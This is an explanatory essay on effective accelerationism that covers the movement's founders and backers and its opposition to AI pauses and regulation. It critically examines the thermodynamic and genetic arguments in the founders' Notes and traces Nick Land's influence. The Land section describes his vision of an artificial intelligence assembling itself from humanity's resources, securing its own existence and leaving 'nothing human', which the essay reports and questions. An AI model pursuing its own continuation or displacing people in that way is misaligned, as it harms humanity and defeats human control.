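# Effective accelerationism and the claim that slowing AI is a moral crime

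## What is effective accelerationism, and who are its adherents?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a loosely organised movement whose followers want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. They expect unrestricted progress to solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change. They trust market competition more than governments to steer that progress, and they oppose most regulation of AI. The movement began in 2022 as little more than an in-joke among a few anonymous accounts on Twitter (now X). By the end of 2023, some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors had put "e/acc" in their profiles. According to Fortune (2023), followers were by then arguing that the only ethically justifiable course was to pursue technological progress almost regardless of the consequences.

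### From a newsletter to a nightclub

The earliest text on effective accelerationism is a Substack newsletter that swarthy, who tweeted as @zestular, published on 31 May 2022 to explain what the term did and did not mean. Three other pseudonymous accounts helped launch the idea: @BasedBeffJezos (a play on the name of Amazon's founder), @bayeslord and @creatine_cycle. Some histories credit the newsletter to all four, but Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, credits it to swarthy alone in its entry *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord followed it with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (the Notes), a list of propositions that derives the case for acceleration from thermodynamics.

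The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, combines effective altruism and accelerationism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where limited money and effort do the most good. Many effective altruists came to think that one answer was preventing AI from destroying humanity, but the founders of e/acc thought this fear was mistaken and harmful. Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia* traces "accelerationist" to Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), in which a band of revolutionaries wants to lift society to a higher level through technology. In 2010, the critical theorist Benjamin Noys used the word for French thinkers of the 1970s who, as he read them, wanted to push capitalism to its extreme. Online factions then shortened it to "/acc" and added prefixes, as in "left/acc" and "right/acc". The founders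 of e/acc followed that pattern and took from the philosopher Nick Land the view of capitalism as a kind of intelligence.

In March 2023 the founders described how the movement began in a Twitter Space, a live audio chat. An attendee's informal notes, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), give the gist but are not a reliable transcript. Beff Jezos recalled a group of friends who met in such chats and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers. They decided to troll the altruists, and a friend he called Zesty (presumably @zestular) came up with the name. Bayeslord said five to twenty people would be listening at three or four in the morning. The group put what he called "a joke label" on beliefs that many people in technology already held. He thought its vagueness had helped it spread, because short principles gave critics little to attack.

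The founders' stated motives were more serious. Beff Jezos said that talented friends had become depressed from reading so much about AI catastrophe, and that he had heard of suicides. He wanted an ideology that would let people feel proud of building things. The motive bayeslord gave was political. He had read *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a recommendation of worldwide surveillance and world government, and he feared that effective altruists were gaining the money and influence to bring about something similar. Bostrom argues only that civilisation would need far stronger policing and global governance if some future technology would otherwise devastate it by default. But bayeslord's reading explains why the founders so often treat a proposal to slow AI as a bid for control.

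Effective accelerationists call someone who wants technology slowed a "decel" (short for decelerationist) and someone who fears that AI may end humanity a "doomer". Both words are insults. "Builder" is a term of praise for someone who starts companies or writes code. The "techno-capital machine" is their name for technology and markets taken together as one self-reinforcing process. Their slogan is "Accelerate or die."

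The movement also has a stated destination, which Beff Jezos describes as climbing the Kardashev scale. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they command. In the version now in common use, a Type I civilisation uses about as much as reaches its planet, Type II the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan turned the steps into a continuous measure:

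K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. Each further tenth of a point takes ten times more power, and Type I, at 10¹⁶ watts, is about five hundred times present use. Adherents see artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as the means of reaching Type I. The scale measures only energy use, so a civilisation could rise on it while its members lived no better.

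The movement's audience stayed small for about a year. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that the first replies to the launch showed as much bafflement and scorn as enthusiasm, and that Beff Jezos conceded his announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. The movement grew in 2023, after ChatGPT brought AI to public attention. That November, in *The Automation Race*, a reprinted New York Times column, Kevin Roose described hundreds of people in a San Francisco nightclub, where the musician Grimes played under a banner with the movement's slogan. He called the evening a coming-out party for a group he had at first dismissed as a fringe novelty.

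### The identification of Beff Jezos

In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon ran the Beff Jezos account. Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist then aged 31, had worked on quantum computing at Google. Besides biographical details, Forbes relied on the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, which compared recordings of Jezos with recordings of Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest because the account had become influential. Verdon confirmed his identity the next day by posting a photograph of himself under his own name. Within the week he gave his side on a podcast, Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), where bayeslord also appeared, still under his pseudonym.

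The disclosure mattered because Verdon runs Extropic, a company that develops hardware for AI. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes its field as thermal computing, an approach that uses the random jitter of electrons in a circuit, which ordinary chips suppress. A slowdown in AI would presumably hurt such a business, so Verdon has a financial reason for his views. That does not show that he holds them for that reason. He has spent his career on physics, and the physics in the Notes resembles the physics behind the chips.

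### Founders, investors and fellow travellers

Journalists use "accelerationist" for people with quite different relations to the movement. Evidence about one sort of person says little about the others.

Verdon and the other early accounts founded the movement and wrote its texts. In the Notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biology as the carrier of intelligence, and Beff calls himself one of the "post-humanists", who expect minds to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT who directs an AI safety group, told Roose that he considered e/acc a dangerous ideology inspired by the replacement of humanity. But Beff and bayeslord have both said repeatedly that they support alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as humans intend, and bayeslord once announced that he did not want to see another tweet claiming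 otherwise. He called alignment "reliability engineering" and added that he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

Investors adopted the label after others had coined it. The most prominent is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the Twitter Space of March 2023 he said he was unsure whether he counted as "a full effective accelerationist", and called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist" instead. He argued that the problem since the 1970s has been stagnation rather than too much change, and that politics becomes a fight over shares when growth stops, so society should "slam the throttle forward". Beff Jezos told him he had nailed it. The Irish Times (2023) reported that by September both Andreessen and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles. In October Andreessen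 published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints" and says that deaths are a form of murder if AI would have prevented them had it not been held back. A month later, when the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman, Andreessen sided with the accelerationists on Twitter (Lichtenberg, 2023).

Tan's version is milder. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post by a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, reproduces a tweet in which Tan calls himself a moderate Democrat, describes e/acc as nonpartisan and says its supporters want "as much human abundance as possible". The blogger found this very funny and took it as proof that e/acc had always been a centrist project. Tan's goal of human abundance also differs considerably from the post-humanism of the Notes. An investor can adopt the label to support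 growth and start-ups without accepting the founders' claims about the universe, and perhaps without having read them.

Some officials and executives resist AI regulation, or attack those who ask for it, without ever claiming to belong to e/acc. After Donald Trump's victory in the 2024 election, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software firm Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape, an ordinary business view that doesn't depend on a theory of techno-capital. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, did invoke effective accelerationism by name, so the boundary is not sharp. Altman once joked to Beff Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me", yet he told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI wanted to work with government to prevent harm. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* recounts how the Department of Defense set off a public quarrel by posting the words "Americanism,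 not Effective Altruism". The department shares e/acc's hostility to effective altruists, but that is not evidence that anyone there shares its goal of climbing the Kardashev scale.

Treating such officials as converts leads to wrong predictions. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* reports that many in the industry backed Trump in the hope of acceleration. But in June 2026 he signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for evaluating the most capable AI models before their release.

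### How many people are there?

Nobody knows how many adherents effective accelerationism (e/acc) has, because the movement calls itself leaderless and has no membership roll or dues. The Beff Jezos account had 67,100 followers in December 2023, when Michelle Santiago Cortés wrote about the fashion for such labels in *E/acc rising*, but followers include critics, journalists and people who are merely amused. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven offshoots with their own labels. The best known of the later branches is defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in late 2023 and which favours speeding up protective technologies in particular.

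Santiago Cortés also noticed that many profiles with "e/acc" in them belonged to ordinary users who, she suspected, wanted to associate themselves with the famous ones. Some adherents do engage with the doctrine. Turing Church's blog post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, for instance, quotes the Notes at length and mostly endorses them. But a tag in a profile does not distinguish these adherents from people who found it funny.

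One informal Twitter poll asked about politics, and self-described adherents split about evenly between left and right. The New Atlantis suggested the result might be meaningful because the community was so close-knit. That gives the poll too much weight, since respondents chose themselves and it predates the 2024 election, when parts of the technology industry moved towards Trump. These figures all date from 2023 or earlier. In September 2026, Jannis Brühl's German newspaper article *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* ("How AI brakers and accelerators fight each other") still presented accelerationism as one of the two poles of the argument over AI risk. But prominence in a debate is a poor guide to the number of adherents, because a few rich and outspoken people can account for much of it.

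### What they oppose

A *slowdown* is any measure that lowers the speed of AI development. The term covers several things that adherents tend to treat as the same.

A *pause* is a temporary halt in training or releasing the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models. The best-known proposal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *Pacing*, a word that came into use in 2026, means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development by agreement, without stopping it. In June 2026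 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but did not yet ask for either to be done.

*Regulation* means binding rules that public authorities make and enforce. It may or may not slow development. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* examined a draft federal bill in June 2026 that would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors. The bill would not limit the speed of development, although an audit takes time and a bad result could delay a release. In the Notes, the founders object that "over-regulating technologies" suppresses variety and so slows progress, but they don't say how much regulation is too much.

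Most proposals to slow AI aim to reduce *existential risk*, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, for example by losing control to machines or a tyranny. In May 2023, leaders at the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". Adherents of e/acc generally think existential risk is negligible. They add that if it were real, many competing AI systems in an open market would contain it better than a government could.

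Someone who held all this as a forecast could revise it if the forecast went wrong, but the moral claim is harder to revise. According to Mother Jones, fans of e/acc believe that faster profit-driven innovation is both inevitable and a moral good, and the manifesto goes further by using the word "murder". Taken literally, that word leaves little room to negotiate, because people do not ordinarily accept murder in exchange for safer products. But the movement's founders say it began as trolling, and Verdon told Forbes that the intensity of Beff Jezos was "what gets algorithmically amplified", while he himself was "just a gentle Canadian". It is therefore unclear whether adherents who call slowing AI a moral crime are stating a commitment that no pause or regulation could satisfy, or using strong language that they drop when there is something to bargain over.

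## Does physics give a reason to speed up AI?

The Notes start from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, whereas arguments for building AI quickly usually start from its benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth. In a few dozen short propositions, Beff and bayeslord go from the origin of life to the case against regulating technology. They describe the list as "quickly put together", so it would be unfair to judge it as a journal article, but they also offer it as an explanation from first principles. If that explanation worked, anyone who slowed AI would be resisting a tendency of nature as well as a few companies.

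Beff and bayeslord begin with physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. As they present it, matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder that rises when useful energy degrades into heat. The universe, they write, "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this. They see life as matter of this kind, which replicates because more copies use up energy faster, so they treat evolution as a special case of the same principle. Intelligence does something similar, but faster, because an animal that recognises patterns in its surroundings can find food without waiting generations for a useful mutation. They call firms and states "meta-organisms" made up of many minds that also compete for resources. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves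 resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation, a view they share with Nick Land. They argue that effective accelerationism should follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along.

In the opening propositions, matter turns free energy (energy that can do work) into entropy, but in the later claim about the will of the universe, civilisations turn free energy into "utility". A bonfire and a hospital can use the same free energy and produce the same entropy. Anyone who prefers the hospital is applying a standard that does not come from thermodynamics.

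### Three theorems under one name

According to the Notes, dissipative adaptation derives from "the Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". There is no such theorem; the phrase combines three separate results.

Gavin Crooks's *fluctuation theorem*, from 1999, compares a process with its exact reversal, like a film played forwards and then backwards. For a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T,

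probability of a path / probability of the reversed path = exp(Q / kT)

where Q is the heat that the path releases into the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules in a living cell. A process that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times likelier than its reversal. A cup that smashes on the floor releases vastly more, which is why nobody sees one reassemble itself.

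The *Jarzynski equality*, which Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997, concerns work. Suppose an experimenter pulls a folded molecule open many times and records the work W that each pull takes. The pulls are fast and wasteful, and W varies from one to the next. Even so,

average of exp(−W / kT) = exp(−ΔF / kT)

where ΔF is the change in free energy, the least work that an infinitely slow pull would need. The experimenter can therefore find an equilibrium quantity without ever coming near equilibrium. The equality follows from a version of Crooks's theorem that deals with work instead of heat. According to Inference, a review of science, experimenters have confirmed both results.

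The *fluctuation-dissipation theorem* is older and narrower. It relates how a system at or very close to equilibrium responds to a small push to how much it jitters when left alone. The simplest case is Einstein's relation for a grain floating in water, D = μkT, where D measures how fast the grain spreads out by chance and μ how fast it drifts per unit of force. Living things are far from equilibrium, so this theorem doesn't cover them, though the other two can.

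The name is muddled, but the bigger problem is that the Notes' conclusion doesn't follow from any of the three. The "exponentially" in "exponentially favors" presumably comes from the exponential in Crooks's theorem, which compares a path only with its own reversal. The Notes need a comparison between different futures. Suppose a system can move to state A, releasing 2 kT, or to state B, releasing 10 kT. Going to A is then about 7 times as likely as coming back from it, and going to B is about 22,000 times as likely as coming back from it. But if a high energy barrier stood in front of B, the system might go to A half the time and to B once in a million tries, and both ratios would still hold. A log would release a lot of heat by burning, but because of such a barrier it can lie in a living room for decades.

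### England's bound on replication

England's *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) extended Crooks's theorem from single paths to conditions that an observer can recognise, such as "one bacterium in the broth" and "two bacteria in the broth". The total entropy produced in going from one condition to another must be at least the logarithm of how many times likelier that change is than its reversal. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some physicists think this extension is unnecessary because the traditional accounting for open systems already covers the entropy those systems produce and exchange. But *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's relation from different assumptions and described its physical principles as credible.

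England then applied it to things that copy themselves. Let g be the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ the rate at which a new copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from. In a short time dt the two probabilities are g·dt and δ·dt. The dt cancels, which leaves

q / T + Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

Here q is the average heat released in making one copy, Δs is the change in entropy inside the system (food included), and the units are chosen so that Boltzmann's constant is 1. Copying something quickly produces at least a certain amount of entropy, and this minimum is higher for more durable copies.

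His main example was *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that divides about every 20 minutes in rich broth. The bound requires the probability that two cells turn back into one cell and its food. Nobody can observe that, so England used an event that he took to be likelier: all the peptide bonds in a cell, the links that hold its proteins together, breaking by chance. A cell has about 1.6 billion of them, and a single bond lasts some 600 years in water. He allowed for the bonds that a growing cell keeps adding, and found that the least improbable collapse would take about a minute. He counted two collapses, because the surviving cell would go on to divide and its daughter would have to collapse as well. The result is

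2 × (20 minutes / 1 minute + 1) = 42 units of entropy per bond

or about 6.7 × 10¹⁰ for the whole cell. The change in internal entropy adds at most about 10 units per bond. The measured heat is 220 units per bond, so the bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum.

England found it remarkable that a cell comes so close to a physical limit, but he did not conclude that cells evolve towards or away from it. He wrote that, under the second law, *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster while releasing the same heat, and that other constraints, such as how fast it assembles proteins, probably hold it back. In MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, he said that bacteria were unlikely to evolve to their most efficient growth rate because they have to do more than replicate.

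The inequality therefore sets a minimum on the entropy that copying produces. It does not imply that replicators which produce more entropy will outcompete others, let alone that the universe tends to produce as much entropy as possible. A replicator that releases more heat could in principle grow faster, but it could also waste the heat.

By England's formula, a replicator can also raise its maximum growth rate by being less durable, which fits badly with the Notes. He compared RNA with its sturdier relative DNA. An RNA molecule that doubles every hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so it would have to release 16 and could not copy itself with the same reaction. England concluded that a replicator may do well by being simpler and quicker to fall apart. If physics favours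 this, it does not obviously lead to greater and smarter civilisations.

The bound may constrain living things even less than England thought. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) extends it from one replicator to a population of n, which adds a term ln n to the right-hand side. Making a copy produces a finite amount of entropy, but ln n grows without limit, so an assumption must be wrong. Kolchinsky argues that no replicator can both copy itself and revert to its original ingredients at constant rates per individual. Real bacteria die by breaking down into waste instead, and no general law ties the speed of that process to the speed of copying.

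Kolchinsky also put an observed death rate into the formula, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. The bound then requires the whole cell to produce only 7.6 units of entropy, compared with the roughly 3.3 × 10¹¹ that *E. coli* produces. Splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's common fuel, produces more than twice the required amount. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory that England used and rejects only the usual interpretation of the bound as a law linking heat to the growth and decay of living things.

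### Dissipative adaptation and its conditions

The Notes rely on dissipative adaptation, a separate and more speculative idea. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), which extends it to quantum systems, defines it as the tendency, under a given drive (an outside source of work), for the most likely and lasting states to be those with a history of absorbing an exceptional amount of work and then releasing it as heat. When particles are shaken at a steady rhythm, for example, some arrangements happen to resonate with it and absorb a lot of energy. That energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. Once they have released it as heat, they lack the energy to cross back, so over time the system drifts into states it can't easily leave.

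The paper that the Notes cite for this is by Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. Unlike Crooks's theorem, it does compare two different futures, A and B, for the same starting point:

ln(probability of A / probability of B) = ΔlnΩ + ΔlnR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that would qualify as the outcome. R is the probability of the reversed process, and it reflects the barriers between the starting point and the outcome, since outcomes that are easy to reach also tend to be easy to leave. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies. So if everything else is equal, the outcome that releases more heat is more likely. But an outcome that releases less heat can easily be more likely overall because of the first two terms.

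Perunov and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their own equation "could be at all useful". Finding the reversal probabilities would require knowing the rates of all the possible transitions, and anyone who knew those could just simulate the system. The averages also depend on events too rare to observe. They reduced these two problems to one by considering only the likely paths, but they still had to hold the equation's first two terms fixed to make their argument.

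The Notes leave out that condition, and so does a sympathetic review, *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), which states flatly that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation. But most of the review is about how the molecular machines in cells use energy well or avoid wasting it, since natural selection should favour the ones that perform well.

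Other work has produced counterexamples to any simple rule. *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states* (2007) describes a chemical reaction that violates the proposed principle that the most stable steady state is the one producing the most entropy. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) cites models of cell sensing in which more dissipation would disrupt the concentrations the cell depends on. According to *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* (2025), many large driven networks settle close to the least entropy production available to them, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the Notes. This isn't a law either, since the same paper includes a three-state system, driven around a cycle, that settles above the minimum.

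Direct tests of dissipative adaptation are scarcer. England's 2015 overview, *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, discusses how the mechanism could account for several existing experiments, which is weaker evidence than a prediction that later came true. The letter in *Inference* described empirical tests as still to come. England also warns in the 2015 paper that dissipation need not rise over time, and that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", according to a passage quoted by a commenter under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

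The post is the most detailed answer to the Notes' use of England. It finds no serious error in his derivation but objects to applying it too broadly. The theory covers a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while something outside does work on it. Earth qualifies, because sunlight drives it and cold space takes its waste heat. But sunlight becomes heat whether it falls on bare rock or a forest. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth does, and nothing lives there. Commenters replied that a tree may dissipate sunlight better than soil, and that the theory might still favour organised structures in some smaller system. That may be true, but a theory that works only when someone chooses the right boundary for the system can't predict the direction of history.

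The universe as a whole does not qualify, since nothing outside it is known to supply it with energy. Even if its entropy is counted, black holes can produce far more than living things could. The post describes a civilisation that uses the entire energy output of its galaxy (Type III on the Kardashev scale) and keeps two black holes of three solar masses each from merging. The author estimates that this would prevent more entropy than the civilisation would produce in three trillion years. If the universe had a will to maximise entropy, matter falling into black holes would serve it far better than civilisations would.

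### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

The Notes also use genetics to support their policy argument. Beff and bayeslord hold that markets with more variety find better uses for resources than central direction does. They call this a "byproduct" of a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their wording, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

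A simple version takes one line to prove. Suppose a population contains several types, and type i makes up a share pᵢ and grows at a fixed rate fᵢ. Faster types gain share at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ is the average growth rate. The average then rises at the rate

Σ pᵢ fᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) = the variance of f

If half of an industry grows by 1% a year and the other half by 3%, the average growth rate is 2%, and it rises by about 0.01 percentage points in the first year. If every firm grew by 2%, the average would not change. Selection also reduces the variety it depends on, so once the slower half has disappeared, improvement stops until someone tries something new. This part of the argument supports the Notes' claim that a society should leave room for experiments.

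But the proof assumes that growth rates stay fixed. When one competitor's success changes the prospects of the others, the rates change too, and competition can make everyone worse off. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If each type spreads in proportion to its score, defectors take over because they always score higher, and the average falls from nearly 3 to 1, even though fitness varies throughout. Fisher's own theorem avoids this problem because it is narrower. The geneticist George Price argued in 1972 that it covers only the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, and leaves out the effects of a changing environment, which includes one's rivals.

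Much of the dispute over slowing AI is about whether its development is more like the industry with fixed growth rates or more like the prisoner's dilemma. People who want an agreed slowdown often say that each laboratory would rather be careful but fears losing to one that isn't. Fisher's theorem can't show whether they are right.

Fitness in the theorem also means only the rate of growth or copying. A firm can grow fast by selling something addictive, or by leaving its pollution for other people to clean up. The argument doesn't count against regulation in particular, either. A ban on a technology reduces variety, but so does a market in which only two or three companies can afford to train the best models. A competition authority that broke up those companies would increase variety.

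### Can anyone steer a complex system?

The Notes give several arguments against top-down control. Regulators work with crude models that follow a rule's consequences only one or two steps ahead. Society is chaotic, so small causes can have large effects, and officials see only part of it. Even a government that could observe everything would have to simplify what it saw into models people can understand. Information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and if someone corrupts the top, the whole system fails. Planners also like uniformity because it makes control easier, but a uniform society adapts badly when circumstances change.

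None of this depends on England's or Crooks's physics. The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" made the central point that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together better than a planning office could. The record of Soviet planning makes this hard to dismiss. So the best part of the Notes' policy argument holds up without the thermodynamics, but it has to be judged as an argument about economics and government, with the exceptions economists usually allow, such as pollution and other harms to third parties.

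Beff and bayeslord mostly argue against what engineers call optimal control, which means choosing every input to bring a system to the best possible state. Few proposals to regulate AI attempt this. A requirement to test a model before release, for example, sets a limit and leaves everything else to the developers. Such limits can work even when a system is hard to predict. Cities build flood walls although nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting when someone will open a window. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold even a chaotic system to a regular pattern, although the systems they studied were far simpler than a society.

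The objection about crude models still has force. If a law restricts AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers may learn to get the same abilities from less, and the law would then burden some of them without making anyone safer. This is a reason to write such laws carefully and revise them often. But if society is too complex for a regulator to foresee the effects of a slowdown, it is also too complex for anyone to foresee the effects of acceleration. Beff and bayeslord ask for "faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and "faith" seems accurate, because their own premises rule out a confident forecast.

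The accelerationists' point about corruption at the top is the hardest to answer. A body with the power to halt AI development everywhere would be dangerous if captured, so anyone who wants a binding global pause has to explain who would oversee that body. But the same worry applies to private hierarchies. If AI becomes as powerful as accelerationists expect, the head of a leading laboratory will also sit at the top of a hierarchy that someone could corrupt.

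The Notes are less hostile to government than the movement's slogans suggest. They accept hierarchies as part of a civilisation's intelligence, provided the hierarchies keep adapting. A footnote describes an "archipelago" of communities with different systems of government that compete for members and capital until several workable models emerge. A federation whose states try out different AI laws and copy the successful ones resembles this arrangement.

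### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the universe did favour futures with more intelligence and more energy use, it would not follow that anyone should help bring them about. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. A cosmic tendency creates a duty only if people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards, and that premise looks implausible once stated. As the LessWrong post remarks, infant death was also natural, and people were right to fight it. The premise would also oblige people to promote the formation of black holes, since the universe tends towards those too. And if a tendency is strong enough to be a law, it is odd that it would need people's help.

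Accelerationists can reply that, whatever philosophers think, selection will favor societies that grow over those that choose to stand still. The Notes come close to this when they predict that higher forms of intelligence "will be naturally statistically favored". This warning deserves attention, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. But a forecast of who will prevail doesn't show that the outcome would be good, and plenty of things have prevailed that nobody should have welcomed. Competitors can also change what it takes to win by agreeing on rules.

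The better reply starts from a value instead of the will of the universe. Beff and bayeslord call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and say that we should maintain it. If life and intelligence are good, ordinary thermodynamics has practical consequences. Living things need a constant supply of free energy. A civilisation confined to one planet can lose everything in a single disaster, and most of the free energy lies elsewhere. So it should grow and eventually spread. This argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because the value is a premise, and it doesn't depend on dissipative adaptation being true.

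The argument from physics is a respectable case for growth over the long run, but it doesn't establish how fast to build AI in the next ten years. Most people who want a pause also value life and intelligence, and they want the pause because they think a careless advance could end both. The two sides therefore disagree about whether faster AI makes survival more or less likely, which depends on AI systems and the people who build them. If life has a billion years ahead of it, a ten-year delay takes up only one hundred-millionth of that time. To argue that such a delay is intolerable, an accelerationist has to count the people who would die during it.

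## What did the movement take from Nick Land, and what did it change?

In a footnote to the Notes, Beff and bayeslord acknowledge that Nick Land emphasised the idea of capitalism as intelligence before they did. In the manifesto, Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and lists him among his patron saints. Andreessen's firm also discussed Land in part of an October 2025 podcast episode, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues). But Land expects the process to end with the disappearance of humanity, and he is close to enthusiastic about that prospect. That makes him an awkward influence for people who want faster AI in order to save lives.

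### The Warwick group

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and his colleague Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of students, artists and musicians who mixed French theory with science fiction, computing and rave music. Mark Fisher, a founding member and later an influential critic of capitalism, recalled in Dazed's *Nick Land Mind Games* that Plant convened the unit and that Land's ideas shaped it after she left. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a reprint of a New Yorker article, its members thought that self-regulating processes underlay genetics, markets and thermodynamics, three subjects that the Notes also combine.

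In a 1993 essay, "Machinic Desire", Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. A year later, at a Warwick conference, he gave a talk called "Meltdown" that few people in the audience understood. He described trade and technology speeding each other up until social order crumbles, and he predicted that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

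Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile from late 2025, compares the invasion to the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a future AI sends agents back in time to secure its own existence. Land treats this as more than a metaphor. When the interviewer asked about his influence on Silicon Valley, he answered that the picture was "completely the other way" and that his ideas were coming back to us. The founders of e/acc more or less dropped the time travel and kept the more ordinary claim that competition is producing AI without anyone having planned it.

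Land's more specific forecasts have a poor record. In 1995 he told The Guardian that a really big upheaval was coming in 1996. He left Warwick in 1998, had a breakdown after heavy amphetamine use, and later reappeared in Shanghai as a right-wing writer.

### Capital as a runaway process

Land's main source is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, and Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether revolutionaries should instead go further into it and "accelerate the process". They thought that capitalism breaks up settled customs, identities and borders, which they called deterritorialisation, but that it also brings such things back, including states, nations and families.

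Land kept the first half of this. When the philosopher Vincent Lê asked him about the other half in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land replied that he didn't really care what Deleuze and Guattari had wanted, and that he loved them insofar as they were accelerationists.

Land states his view most clearly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), which starts from the difference between negative and positive feedback. Negative feedback keeps a system near where it was, as when a thermostat turns the heating down in a room that is too warm. Positive feedback pushes a system further in the direction it is already going, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Land thinks that trade and industry form a positive feedback loop. Trade pays for machines, machines make more goods to trade, and each round is larger than the last.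 The loop has no goal except its own growth, and he calls humanity "its temporary host, not its master".

In the conversation, Lê explained why capitalism could be called intelligent, and Land said he agreed with a huge amount of the explanation. On Lê's account, competition forces producers to invest most of their profits in better means of production, because those who spend the money on themselves fall behind. Prices then show which improvements work, through lower costs and higher profits. So capitalism tries things out, tests them and builds on whatever succeeds, without anyone having to be in charge. Eventually it produces machines that can do some of the trying and testing themselves. On this view, today's AI is a continuation of capitalism on better hardware.

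Land's account is persuasive if "intelligence" means solving problems by blind trial and selection, as evolution does. Few people would say that evolution wants anything, and the account becomes much more speculative when Land writes as though capital had interests of its own and were using people to pursue them.

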